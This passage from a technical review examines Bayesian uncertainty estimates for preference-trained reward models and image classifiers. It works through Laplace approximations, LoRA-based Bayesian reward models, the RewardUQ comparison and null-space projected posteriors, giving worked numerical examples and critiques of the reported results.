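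Two new recordings were enough to answer the question, although at least 51 of the 64 directions are still unconstrained with 14 recordings. Both came from the policies concerned, so the new comparisons constrained the directions that those two predictions depended on.

Brown and colleagues also tested recordings of people who played well, badly or perversely. The recordings for each game were all the same length. In Beam Rider, one person pretended to play, moving and firing while trying not to hit anything. The samples correctly ranked this below a good attempt and a poor one. But in both games they tested, ranking by 5th percentile gave the same order as ranking by mean, so the lower bound revealed no problems beyond those the mean had already shown.

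### The Laplace approximation

Markov chain sampling works well with 64 weights but becomes slow with many thousands. The Laplace approximation replaces the chain with one calculation. A developer trains the reward model as usual, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the fitted parameters θ̂, and treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on θ̂. The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is nearly flat.

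For preference data, let m be the margin of the preferred response in one comparison, and let p = σ(m) be the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. The loss is −log p. Its first derivative with respect to m is −(1 − p), and its second derivative, the curvature, is p(1 − p).

The parameters affect this loss only through m. Let g be the gradient of the preferred response's reward minus the gradient of the other response's reward, so that g lists how much the margin changes with each parameter. By the chain rule, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters is

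p(1 − p) ggᵀ − (1 − p)∇²m.

The last term contains the curvature of the margin. It is zero when the reward is linear in the parameters, which is the case when only the last layer varies. When other parameters vary, developers usually drop the term because it can make some of the calculated variances negative.

The remaining term, p(1 − p)ggᵀ, penalises movement along g and no other direction. Adding up all the comparisons, with a normal prior of variance 1/λ on each parameter, gives the curvature matrix

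H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI,

where I is the identity matrix. The approximate posterior is a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹.

For a new pair of responses with gradient difference g*, the variance of the margin is then

g*ᵀ H⁻¹ g*.

Replacing g* with the gradient of one response's reward gives the variance of that response's score. Both formulas use linearisation, which approximates the reward as a linear function of the parameters near θ̂.

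In the two-feature example, g is the feature difference. With 100 training comparisons that each have a feature difference of (1, 1), a fitted probability of 0.88 and λ = 1, the curvature along (1, 1)/√2 is 100 × 0.105 × 2 + 1 = 22. The standard deviation in that direction is 1/√22, or 0.21, as in the first section. The comparisons add no curvature along (1, −1)/√2, so the curvature there is λ and the variance equals the prior variance.

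The formula gives each direction a variance that reflects how much the data constrain it, so it doesn't need the cutoff that null-space Monte Carlo uses.

### Confident predictions add almost no constraint

The factor p(1 − p) makes comparisons count very unequally.

| Margin | Probability p | p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed to match one at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
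| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 101 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 746 |

Reducing the model's predicted margin from 8 to 7 lowers the probability of the observed choice only from 0.9997 to 0.9991, so the label provides little information about the margin's exact size.

If the raters in the two-feature example had chosen the longer, more correct response 98% of the time instead of 88%, the same 100 comparisons would leave a standard deviation of 0.47 along (1, 1)/√2 instead of 0.21. A network trained until nearly all its margins are large can end up with a curvature matrix close to λI. Its Laplace spread is then close to the prior's, even along directions tested in many comparisons.

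Part of that spread comes from error in the approximation. Confident comparisons barely limit how large a margin can grow, but they make a margin with the wrong sign very unlikely. A normal distribution cannot represent this asymmetry. For example, if a model has one weight with a prior standard deviation of 4, and ten comparisons with a feature difference of 1 all go the same way, the fitted weight is 3.7 and the Laplace standard deviation is 1.9. This implies a 2% chance that the weight is negative. Under the exact posterior, the chance is about 0.007%, because a negative weight would make ten unanimous choices very unlikely. Sampling with a Markov chain avoids this error if the chain runs for long enough.

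### Laplace on a language model's adapters

A full curvature matrix has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so it is too large to use for a whole language model. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied the Laplace approximation only to the parameters added by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a pretrained weight matrix W₀, giving W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 512 rows and 512 columns, B could have 8 columns and A could have 8 rows. Training then adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 262,144.

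Yang and colleagues tested the method with simulated preferences. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters generated two responses to each prompt, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, labelled the better one. They treated these labels as ground truth and used them to train a reward model with 70 million parameters, then applied the Laplace approximation to its adapters.

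For the test, the policy wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The ordinary small reward model selected the response with the highest score. The Bayesian version first lowered each score by a multiple of its variance or standard deviation. In both cases, the large reward model scored the selected response.

This search went much further than the best-of-64 test of Eisenstein and colleagues. With the ordinary reward model, the true quality of the chosen response began to fall once n was large. Lowering uncertain scores improved the results considerably. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better. An ensemble of small reward models also did much better than a single one, and combining the ensemble with the Laplace penalty did better still. Yang and colleagues plot these comparisons but do not give numerical values for the gains.

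The same large model provided the labels and the final judgement, so all the errors in the test come from the small reward model and its limited data. With human labels, raters' mistakes would also enter the training data, and the Laplace spread would not reveal them. The paper's conclusion also claims a benefit in reinforcement learning, but its results cover only best-of-n.

The formula for the ensemble assumes that the members' errors are independent, so the variance of their average falls in proportion to the number of members. With five members, each with a variance of 1, the average has a variance of 0.2. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier ensemble example, it would be 0.68. The members here differed only in their random seeds, which set the adapters' starting values and the order of the data, so their errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. The combined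 penalty was therefore probably too small for the uncertainty it was meant to represent, although it still helped.

### Choosing comparisons with a Bayesian last layer

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) restricted the approximation further, to the roughly 512 parameters of the last layer, which is few enough to calculate and invert the exact curvature matrix. But training also changed about 6 million other parameters, which the calculation treated as known.

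The algorithm used the spread to decide which comparisons to label. For each prompt, the policy wrote several responses. The algorithm drew one set of last-layer weights from the posterior and selected the response that scored highest with those weights. It then chose a second response for comparison, using one of two rules or a mixture of them. One rule favoured other high-scoring responses, and the other selected the response for which the predicted preference probability was most uncertain. Another reward model labelled the pairs in place of a human rater.

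The table shows how often the resulting reward models, built on a 70-million-parameter language model, were right on held-out comparisons.

| How the algorithm chose the rival | 1,400 training comparisons (mean of three runs) | 3,500 training comparisons (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mixture | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| High-scoring | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| No rule: both responses random | 56.1% | 54.9% |

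Every version beat random choice, a better result than Gleave and Irving got from ensembles of larger models. But the evidence that the uncertainty estimates caused the gain is weak. With 3,500 comparisons, the rule that relied most on uncertainty did worst of the three, and the one that chose high-scoring rivals did best. Comparing good responses with each other may help regardless of the uncertainty estimates. The larger experiment was also run only once, and random choice did slightly worse in it than with 1,400 comparisons, so differences of a few points may be noise.

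### Four methods side by side

These studies each used a different model, data set and measure of success. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four common methods under the same conditions:

- Twenty small neural networks, each trained to turn the features of one frozen language model into a reward.
- Eight LoRA adapters, each with its own output layer.
- A single policy trained by DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward for each response. Twenty random masks switch off some of its final features, and the implied reward varies from mask to mask. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout.
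- A Bayesian linear layer on a frozen language model, with a Laplace approximation.

Some newer methods do not sample parameters. For example, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a network to output a distribution over the preference probability.

The ETH group added a penalty to the two ensembles that pulls each member towards its own random starting point. This preserves the members' differences along unconstrained directions, which ordinary weight decay would remove. A second penalty, taken from Eisenstein and colleagues, keeps rewards centred on zero.

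The language models came from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The group also used Skywork reward models, which another developer had trained from Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 26 million preference pairs. The group tested the adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required. The training sets had roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The final test was RewardBench.

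### Measuring accuracy and bounds

Each method gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, and the interval for its true reward runs from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. *RewardUQ* combines accuracy and confidence into a ranking score:

CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

Here a is the accuracy, CT is the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and right, and CF is the share on which it is confident and wrong.

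Suppose a model is right on 80 comparisons out of 100 and is confident about 40 of those and 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is 0.4/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that reports no uncertainty is confident about everything and scores 0.8/0.84 − 0.2/0.36 = 0.40. So a model can score higher even though its uncertainty estimates are useless. The score also rises with accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the model without uncertainty would score 0.62.

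Two calibration measures partly guard against this. The expected calibration error groups comparisons by predicted probability and measures how far each group's average prediction is from the observed share of preferences. The expected bound calibration error does the same for the upper and lower bounds, but counts an error only when the observed share lies outside the bound. If the upper bounds in a group average 0.7, an observed share of 0.75 gives an error of 0.05, while a share of 0.5 gives none. Very wide bounds therefore pass this test automatically.

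The ETH group chose each method's settings on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons. They required the first error to be at most 0.05 and the second at most 0.01, then took the settings with the highest ranking score. One setting for the Bayesian layer was λ, whose candidate values correspond to prior variances from 10 to 1,000. The width of the bounds on unusual responses therefore depends on λ, but the validation data provide little basis for choosing it because they came from the same source as the training data.

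The meaning of "confident" also differs between methods. The bounds extend two standard deviations each way for the small networks and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian layer. That layer's curvature matrix also omits the factor p(1 − p), because the factor changes with the weights and would have to be recalculated throughout active learning. Because the factor is at most 0.25, omitting it makes the data seem at least four times as informative. In the two-feature example, the standard deviation would shrink from 0.21 to 0.07 along the constrained direction and stay the same along the unconstrained one.

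Using a separate interval for each response has the opposite effect. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.9, their margin has a standard deviation of only 0.9. At two standard deviations, a margin of 1.8 is enough to tell which response is better, but separate intervals of the same width in standard deviations overlap until the margin exceeds 8. The correlation can be high in practice, since most of the variation in the scores that Banerjee and colleagues measured was common to both responses. The centring penalty removes some of this shared variation for the ensembles, but the Bayesian layer has no such penalty.

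### What mattered in the comparison

The Bayesian linear layer had the best ranking score in most settings, but it did worse than the set of small networks after training on UltraFeedback. *RewardUQ* therefore recommends neither as a general choice.

The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Starting from a Skywork reward model raised accuracy and the share of comparisons on which the model was confident and right. The gain was largest for the two methods that keep the language model frozen, because they depend entirely on its features. On an ordinary Qwen 3 model, those two methods did worse than adapters and dropout, which also train deeper parts of the network.

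Starting from Skywork helps partly because it was trained on more data. Its 26 million pairs are about 95 times the largest of the three training sets and more than 400 times the smallest. Those pairs shaped the features, but the Bayesian layer's curvature matrix is computed only from the comparisons used to train that layer. As with ensembles that share frozen features, the calculated spread doesn't reflect any difference between responses that the features don't capture.

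Increasing model size gave diminishing returns on the ranking score. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence. As models grew, confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. The score's formula may also explain some of the levelling-off, because it penalises confident errors heavily at high accuracy.

Calibration differed little between methods. For the Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, the calibration error was below 0.1 and the bound error was below 0.01. Across all settings, the calibration error was typically below 0.1 and the bound error below 0.04, but the small networks' bound error rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Smaller models tended to predict probabilities near 50%, and their predictions further from 50% were slightly overconfident.

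None of these figures covers the outputs of optimised policies. The ETH group tested only the fixed pairs in RewardBench and left out reinforcement learning to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the effects of policy training. Training a policy against one of these reward models would favour responses that the reward model overrates, and bounds that hold for ordinary pairs could fail on those responses. The idle Atari policy and the best of 12,500 responses are closer to that situation, though they involve much smaller models.

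### A simpler way to get good calibration

Good average calibration does not require a posterior. Temperature scaling divides every margin from an ordinary fitted reward model by the same number, chosen on held-out data. This can correct general overconfidence, but it never changes which response scores higher, and it assigns the same confidence to any two pairs with the same margin, even if one pair is unusual. As with Gleave and Irving's ensembles, good calibration does not show that a method can identify its worst predictions.

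In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared temperature scaling with several Bayesian treatments of LoRA adapters, including the Laplace version, on multiple-choice and other question-answering problems rather than preference comparisons. On a standard test of this kind, temperature scaling was about as well calibrated as two recent Bayesian methods. The Bayesian methods did better than ordinary training when there were few training examples, but this advantage disappeared with more data. This is expected when test questions resemble the training questions, because more data then narrows the spread in the directions that affect the answers.

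Unusual inputs were a better test of the Bayesian methods. When Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images, ordinary models remained confident in their wrong answers, while the Bayesian ones, including Laplace, became much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive, but this does not show that it detected the noise, since a temperature above 1 makes a model less certain about every input.

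In active learning, most of the Bayesian methods clearly improved the predicted probabilities, but Laplace did not. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that its curvature estimates were poor because each round began with so few labels. Laplace gave inconsistent results across data sets, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than the other methods' did, even though it covered only the adapters.

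## Null-space sampling in large neural networks

Applying the Laplace approximation to every layer of a network would need a curvature matrix too large to store. One shortcut is to keep only the matrix's diagonal, which gives each parameter its own variance but ignores how changes in different parameters can cancel out. In Bayesian neural networks, averaging predictions over sampled parameters often gives worse answers than the fitted network alone. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, partly blame approximations like this one. They instead sample only along directions that the training data leave unconstrained, in all layers at once, and they tested this method on images.

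### Samples that no longer fit the data

The two-feature example shows what goes wrong with the diagonal. With a prior variance of 1, the standard deviations of the margins are:

| Training comparisons | Curvature matrix | Training pair (1, 1) | New pair (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Full | 0.30 | 2.84 |
| 100 | Diagonal only | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | Full | 0.03 | 2.83 |
| 10,000 | Diagonal only | 0.04 | 0.10 |

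The data fix the sum of the two weights, so a sample that raises one weight should lower the other. A diagonal approximation varies the weights independently, so its samples spread too much along (1, 1), which worsens the fit, and far too little along (1, −1). After 10,000 comparisons, it gives almost no uncertainty for a pair about which the data provide no information.

Miani and colleagues show the same effect in a small regression network. The diagonal approximation underestimated uncertainty in a gap between the training points, while the uncertainty from their method increased there.

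They also prove that the full linearised Laplace approximation leaves some variance on every training prediction, which they count as underfitting. But the proof assumes a noise variance of 1 for each output, and if the labels are that noisy, some uncertainty about the training predictions is correct. The average linearised output also stays at its fitted value, because the samples are centred on the fitted parameters. The argument is therefore strongest for data with little noise, such as clear photographs with correct labels, and they limit their definition of underfitting to such data.

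### The projected posterior

Let f(θ, x) be a network's output for input x, and let θ̂ be the fitted parameters. The gradient of one output at θ̂ is a row of numbers, one for each parameter, that describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. For a network with P parameters, O outputs and N training inputs, stacking these rows gives the Jacobian J, a matrix with N × O rows and P columns. It corresponds to the groundwater modellers' matrix of sensitivities. A parameter change v lies in the null space of J if Jv = 0.

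The method draws a random vector ε from a normal distribution with variance 1/λ in every coordinate, removes the part that would affect the training outputs, and adds the rest to θ̂:

θ = θ̂ + (I − Π)ε, where Π = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹J.

The matrix Π projects a vector onto the space spanned by the training gradients, so I − Π projects it onto the null space. The predictions come from the linearised network,

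f_lin(θ, x) = f(θ̂, x) + J(x)(θ − θ̂),

where J(x) contains the rows for input x. Two lemmas describe the result:

- For every training input xᵢ, f_lin(θ, xᵢ) = f(θ̂, xᵢ). Every sample gives the same linearised prediction, so its variance is zero.
- For a new input x*, the variance of f_lin(θ, x*) is positive if adding the rows of J(x*) to J increases its rank. With one output, this means that the new gradient g* is not a combination of the training gradients.

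In the one-output case, the variance is ‖(I − Π)g*‖²/λ, the squared length of the part of g* outside the span of the training gradients, divided by λ. For the pair that differs by (1, −3), that part is (2, −2), whose squared length is 8. With λ = 1, the variance is therefore 8, as in the first section. A pair that differs by (2, 2) has zero variance because its difference is twice a training difference.

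Miani and colleagues correctly conclude that unusual inputs are guaranteed more variance than the training data. Ordinary test inputs usually get some variance too, because their gradients are rarely exact combinations of the training gradients. The lemmas don't show that unusual inputs get more variance than ordinary test inputs, so this has to be tested.

The formula keeps whatever null-space component θ̂ already has, whereas null-space Monte Carlo replaces that component with a draw from the prior. Suppose one developer's training run ends at weights (1, 1) and another's at (2, 0). With λ = 1, both developers find a standard deviation of 2.83 for the new pair's margin, but the first gets a mean of −2 and the second a mean of 2, and the data give no reason to prefer either mean. The first developer would calculate a 24% chance that the short correct response has the higher reward, and the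 second would calculate 76%.

### Setting the width

As before, the spread depends on a prior variance, here 1/λ, that the data cannot determine. Miani and colleagues choose the λ that makes the training data most probable under an approximation. Their derivation leads to λ = k/‖θ̂‖², where k is the number of constrained directions, but the paper's final formula is the inverse, ‖θ̂‖²/k.

In the two-feature example, k is 1 and ‖θ̂‖² is 2. The derived formula gives a standard deviation of 4 for the new pair's margin, and the printed one gives 2. For a large network, the two could differ by orders of magnitude. The difference affects predicted probabilities but not tests that only rank inputs by variance, because λ scales all the variances equally.

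Even the derived formula relies on an analogy. It uses the size of the fitted weights to set the variance along directions the data do not constrain.

### Alternating projections

For a network with 28 million parameters, Π would have 784 trillion entries. The formula for Π avoids storing it but requires inverting JJᵀ, an NO × NO matrix. With 50,000 images and ten classes, this matrix has 250 billion entries.

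Miani and colleagues avoid both matrices by using the fact that a direction is unconstrained by the whole data set only if it is unconstrained by every part of it. They divide the data into small batches and apply a method that John von Neumann published in 1949:

1. For each batch b, with gradients J_b, compute and store the inverse of J_bJ_bᵀ. With 16 images and ten classes, this matrix is only 160 by 160.
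2. Draw a random vector ε.
3. For each batch in turn, replace ε with ε − J_bᵀ(J_bJ_bᵀ)⁻¹J_bε, which removes the part that would change that batch's outputs.
4. Repeat step 3 for a chosen number of passes through the data.
5. Add the result to θ̂.

Several passes are necessary because correcting for one batch can undo part of the correction for another. One pass is enough if two batches' gradients are at right angles. But if each batch has one gradient and the two are 10 degrees apart, 15 passes can leave more than 60% of a sample's length along a direction that should have been removed. Almost none remains after 1,000 passes.

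The paper's formula for the speed of convergence multiplies the squared cosines of the angles between batches, which cannot be right for more than two batches. One batch at right angles to all the others would make the predicted error zero after one pass, even if two other batches were nearly parallel. The method still converges, but the formula can't be used to determine how many passes are enough.

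Standard software can compute the products J_bε and J_bᵀu, for any vector u, without building J_b. Each pass therefore takes about as much computation as one epoch of training. Memory use is also close to that of training.

That is the computation needed for a single sample. The main image experiments used 1,000 passes for each of 30 samples, or roughly 30,000 epochs' worth of computation if nothing is shared between samples. In another experiment, Miani and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks for comparison. At the 50 epochs they used for a single network, this would take 500 epochs. Their method can start from a network that someone else has already trained, but these figures don't support the claim that it generally takes less computation than an ensemble.

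### Networks with many outputs

The batch matrices grow quickly with the number of outputs. For ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a batch of 16 images would need a matrix with 256 million entries, and there would be more than 60,000 batches.

For such cases, Miani and colleagues replace an image's 1,000 output gradients with the single gradient of its loss. This "loss-projected" version holds each training image's loss constant to a first approximation but lets the outputs change. For example, probability can move from one wrong class to another while the correct class's probability stays the same. For a model with one output, the two versions have the same null space.

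### Results on small image classifiers

The first large set of experiments used two standard networks. LeNet classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and a ResNet classified small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). The comparison methods included last-layer and diagonal Laplace approximations and SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training.

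On ordinary test images, the projected posterior matched the fitted network's accuracy to three decimal places on all four data sets. On CIFAR-10, both classified 89.4% of images correctly, compared with 87.2% for diagonal Laplace and 86.5% for SWAG. Diagonal Laplace was at a disadvantage because its samples went through the full network, while the projected samples used the linearised one. SWAG was the most accurate method on MNIST, at 98.2% against 97.7%.

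The samples agree so closely with the fitted network that they are also overconfident. On CIFAR-10, average confidence was 95.2% with or without projection, almost six percentage points above accuracy.

The next test was whether the variance could identify images of a kind the network had not learned to classify. The table shows the chance that a random image of this kind gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The fitted network's score is based on its highest class probability.

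| Training images | Unusual images | Fitted network | Projected | Loss-projected | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Diagonal Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.888 | 0.904 | 0.893 | 0.916 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Japanese characters | 0.664 | 0.867 | 0.907 | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.683 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.863 | 0.798 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
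| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.966 | 0.777 | 0.914 | 0.917 |

Networks trained on images of clothing were bad at detecting images that showed no clothes, and the projected variance helped a great deal. In the other cases, it was no better or only slightly better than the fitted network's own confidence.

The loss-projected version made ordinary predictions worse. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 94.9% and average confidence fell from 98.1% to 81.3%. The average negative log-probability of the correct label, where lower is better, rose from 0.08 to 1.23 on MNIST and from 0.42 to 2.64 on CIFAR-10.

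Miani and colleagues nevertheless report that this version improves calibration, because its expected calibration error on MNIST fell from 0.787 to 0.666, but these values are inconsistent with their other results. The comparison model is wrong 2.3% of the time and its confidence averages 1.9 points below 100%, so its calibration error cannot exceed 0.042. For the loss-projected version, the gap between average confidence and accuracy alone implies an error of at least 0.136, so loss projection made calibration on MNIST worse.

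### Faces, and a comparison with an ensemble

In a harder detection test, Miani and colleagues trained a network with about 4 million parameters to label attributes in photographs of faces. They removed from the training data every image of a person who was bald or had eyeglasses or a mustache. They then checked whether each method assigned higher uncertainty to those faces, and to photographs of food, than to ordinary faces.

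| Method | Food | Bald | Eyeglasses | Mustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted network's largest output | 0.959 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.957 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Projected | 0.958 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Loss-projected | 0.947 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Laplace with 300 directions | 0.954 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Projection with 300 directions | 0.954 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
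| Diagonal Laplace | 0.797 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The projected posterior was clearly better than the ensemble at identifying bald faces and somewhat better for mustaches. The difference for eyeglasses is too small to matter, especially since the ensemble results come from a single ensemble, with no measure of how much they vary. Food was easy for nearly every method.

In the rows with 300 directions, both methods found the 300 most strongly constrained directions. The Laplace version gave them a small variance and the projection gave them none, but the scores were identical. Diagonal Laplace did much worse. So most of the gains seem to come from tracking how parameters compensate for one another, and setting the variance of constrained directions to exactly zero adds little.

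Local ensembles, an earlier method by David Madras, James Atwood and Alexander D'Amour, also moves a fitted network along directions that hardly affect its loss. It scored 0.79, 0.73 and 0.63 on the three kinds of faces, close to the projected posterior's scores. But it must store every constrained direction it finds, and each is a vector with one entry per network parameter.

### The 28-million-parameter transformer

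The largest test used a Swin transformer, a vision model with 28 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet. Miani and colleagues ran only the loss-projected version on it, with 15 passes and five samples.

| Measure | Fitted network | Loss-projected |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 71.6% |
| Negative log-probability of the correct label | 1.358 | 1.427 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.136 | 0.107 |
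| Detection of unfamiliar scenes | 0.751 | 0.756 |

Calibration improved, but accuracy fell by a point and detection hardly changed. These results come from a single run, without error estimates. The experiment shows that the calculation is possible at this size, which was its main purpose. It doesn't show that the good results from smaller networks carry over, because the version that produced most of them was too computationally demanding to run. Fifteen passes may have left much of the weakly constrained variation in the samples, which could explain part of the lost accuracy.

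### Gradients for a reward model

The Bayesian reward models that Hong and colleagues list in their 2026 review of related work use Laplace approximations, ensembles or networks that output their own uncertainty. Neither the approaches they list nor the four methods that the ETH group compared sample from a null space.

Preference data constrain margins, so each comparison's row in J would have to be the gradient difference g that the Laplace approximation also uses.

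Each training pair needs a single row for the difference between its two responses, rather than a separate row for each response's score. Suppose the responses have features (3, 2) and (2, 1). Their difference gives the row (1, 1), which correctly leaves the direction (1, −1) unconstrained. Separate rows (3, 2) and (2, 1) would fix both scores and span the whole plane, leaving no direction unconstrained, so the calculated spread would wrongly be zero for every new pair.

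A reward model outputs one margin per comparison, so it avoids the problem that forced the switch to loss projection on ImageNet. For a data set like that of Eisenstein and colleagues, with about 22,000 comparisons, batches of 16 would need 1,375 inverse matrices of 256 entries each. The full matrix JJᵀ would have 484 million entries and could also fit in memory. Computing it would require about 242 million dot products between gradients, but only once. Each sample would then take about two passes through the data. For the largest training set in the ETH comparison, with 273,000 comparisons, the matrix would have about 75 billion entries, and alternating projections would be a better option.

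Without that shortcut, a single null-space sample with 15 passes takes as much compute as fine-tuning seven or eight more reward models for two epochs each. Null-space sampling would then be worth using only if it reached directions that retraining leaves unchanged. The method would also have to work on much larger models, since the smallest reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues have eight times as many parameters as the transformer.

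Sampling across all layers relaxes the limit that frozen features impose but doesn't remove it. If the network processes two responses almost identically, their gradients nearly cancel in g*, and the calculated spread is close to zero.

### Noisy comparisons

For a linearised model with a normal prior centred on θ̂, Bayes' rule gives the projected posterior as the noise in the training outputs shrinks to zero. In this limit, each direction is either completely free or completely fixed. Miani and colleagues leave the use of the projected posterior on high-noise data, which include human preferences, as an open problem.

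As *RewardUQ* points out, the Bradley-Terry model treats each response's reward as fixed and puts all the randomness in the rater's choice, so a single choice gives little information about the size of a margin. Suppose a margin has a prior standard deviation of 2.83 and no other comparison bears on it. Under the Laplace approximation, one comparison reduces this to 1.63 at best, whereas null-space projection reduces it to zero.

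The projection also ignores how informative each comparison is. In the Laplace approximation, a comparison with a margin of 8 constrains the model about 1/750 as much as one at even odds. The projection treats the two as equally binding, because multiplying a row of J by any positive number doesn't change the null space of J.

When labels conflict, null-space projection can assign zero spread to a prediction that the data barely constrain. Suppose the training data contain just two pairs, with feature differences of (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), and raters prefer the first response in one pair and the second in the other. The pairs are nearly identical, so the disagreement is probably noise. But their differences span the whole plane, which leaves no null space, so projection gives the new pair (1, −3) a spread of zero. The Laplace approximation with λ = 1 gives its margin a standard deviation of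 about 3.0, barely less than the 3.16 before any data.

Miani and colleagues prove that their covariance matrix differs from the Laplace one by at most 1/(τ + λ), where τ is the smallest non-zero curvature that the data provide. In the original example with 100 identical comparisons, τ is 21, so the difference is at most 1/22. With the two conflicting pairs, τ is less than 0.001, so the bound is almost 1, which is the entire prior variance. Large networks have many weakly constrained directions, so the bound may be of little use for them.

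To allow for noise, a developer could borrow the groundwater modellers' cutoff and treat a direction as unconstrained if the data provide less curvature along it than the prior does. Stopping the alternating projections early has a similar effect because they remove weakly constrained directions last, but the cutoff then depends on the number of passes instead of the noise. The most direct solution is to sample from the full linearised Laplace posterior, which keeps some variance in every direction. Miani and colleagues cite a method by Javier Antorán and colleagues that does this by drawing a random starting sample and refining it with gradient steps.

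The noise model also affects which directions count as unconstrained. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a language model to output a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward, instead of a single fixed reward. The probability of a preference then depends on both the difference between the means and the combined standard deviation. A mean margin of 2 with no spread predicts a preference 88% of the time, and so does a mean margin of about 3.2 with a combined standard deviation of 2. A projection that fixes only each comparison's loss lets samples move between these two settings, while one that fixes the means and standard deviations does not, even though both settings fit the recorded choice equally well.

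## How non-linearity and high dimension distort the estimated spread

Null-space sampling moves in straight lines away from the fitted parameters. In a linear model, if a small step in some direction leaves the training margins unchanged, a larger step in that direction does too. A neural network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next, so moving far in a direction that looks unconstrained at the fitted parameters can worsen the fit.

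### A product of two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁w₂x for an input x. The training data fix the output at 1 when x is 1, and training ends with both weights at 1. The unconstrained direction is (1, −1), as in the pumping-test example. A step of 0.5 along it, to (1.5, 0.5), lowers the output at x = 1 from 1 to 0.75.

Recalibration adds 0.118 to both weights, giving (1.618, 0.618), and their product is again 1. These weights are far from (1, 1) but give the same output for every x, because the output depends only on the product. The settings that fit the data lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and every point on that curve gives the same function.

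The correct predictive spread is therefore zero for every input, but a sampler can easily produce a nonzero one. Suppose it shifts the two weights by z along (1, −1)/√2, where z is standard normal, and runs the model at each new setting. The output is then (1 − z²/2)x. At x = 10 it averages 5 instead of 10, with a standard deviation of about 7. In the linearised model, the changes in the two weights cancel, so the output is 10 in every sample. Recalibrating each sample also gives 10.

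Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, study nearly the same model, w₁ · ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying w₂ by a positive number and dividing w₁ by the same number leaves every output unchanged. They call such a change a reparameterisation and use it to explain a puzzle about the Laplace approximation. Parameters sampled from the approximation give poor predictions in the actual network but better ones in the linearised network, even though linearising adds a further approximation.

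Their explanation is that the unconstrained part of each sample cancels out of the linearised network's training predictions but not the actual network's. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images from ten classes, where guessing would give about 10%.

| Data set | Laplace samples, actual network | Laplace samples, linearised network | Diffusion, actual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
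| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

The actual network does better on CIFAR-10 partly because Roy and colleagues had to narrow the prior there to get meaningful samples. A narrow enough prior makes any sampler fit well, but it also removes nearly all the predictive spread.

The diffusion in the last column takes many small random steps and recalculates the curvature matrix as it goes, so its path can bend. It moves only in directions that change the training outputs, so its high accuracy doesn't show that a sampler can travel far through the null space of a real network. Roy and colleagues also define a diffusion that follows the curved set of equally good fits. They prove that it leaves every training output unchanged, and that it gives the output for a new input some spread if a path through that set changes that output. The product model has no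 such path.

Adding training data while keeping the number of parameters fixed shrinks the null space. In an experiment that did this, the samples fitted better, which is further evidence for the proposed explanation. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, however, because more data also narrows the posterior along constrained directions.

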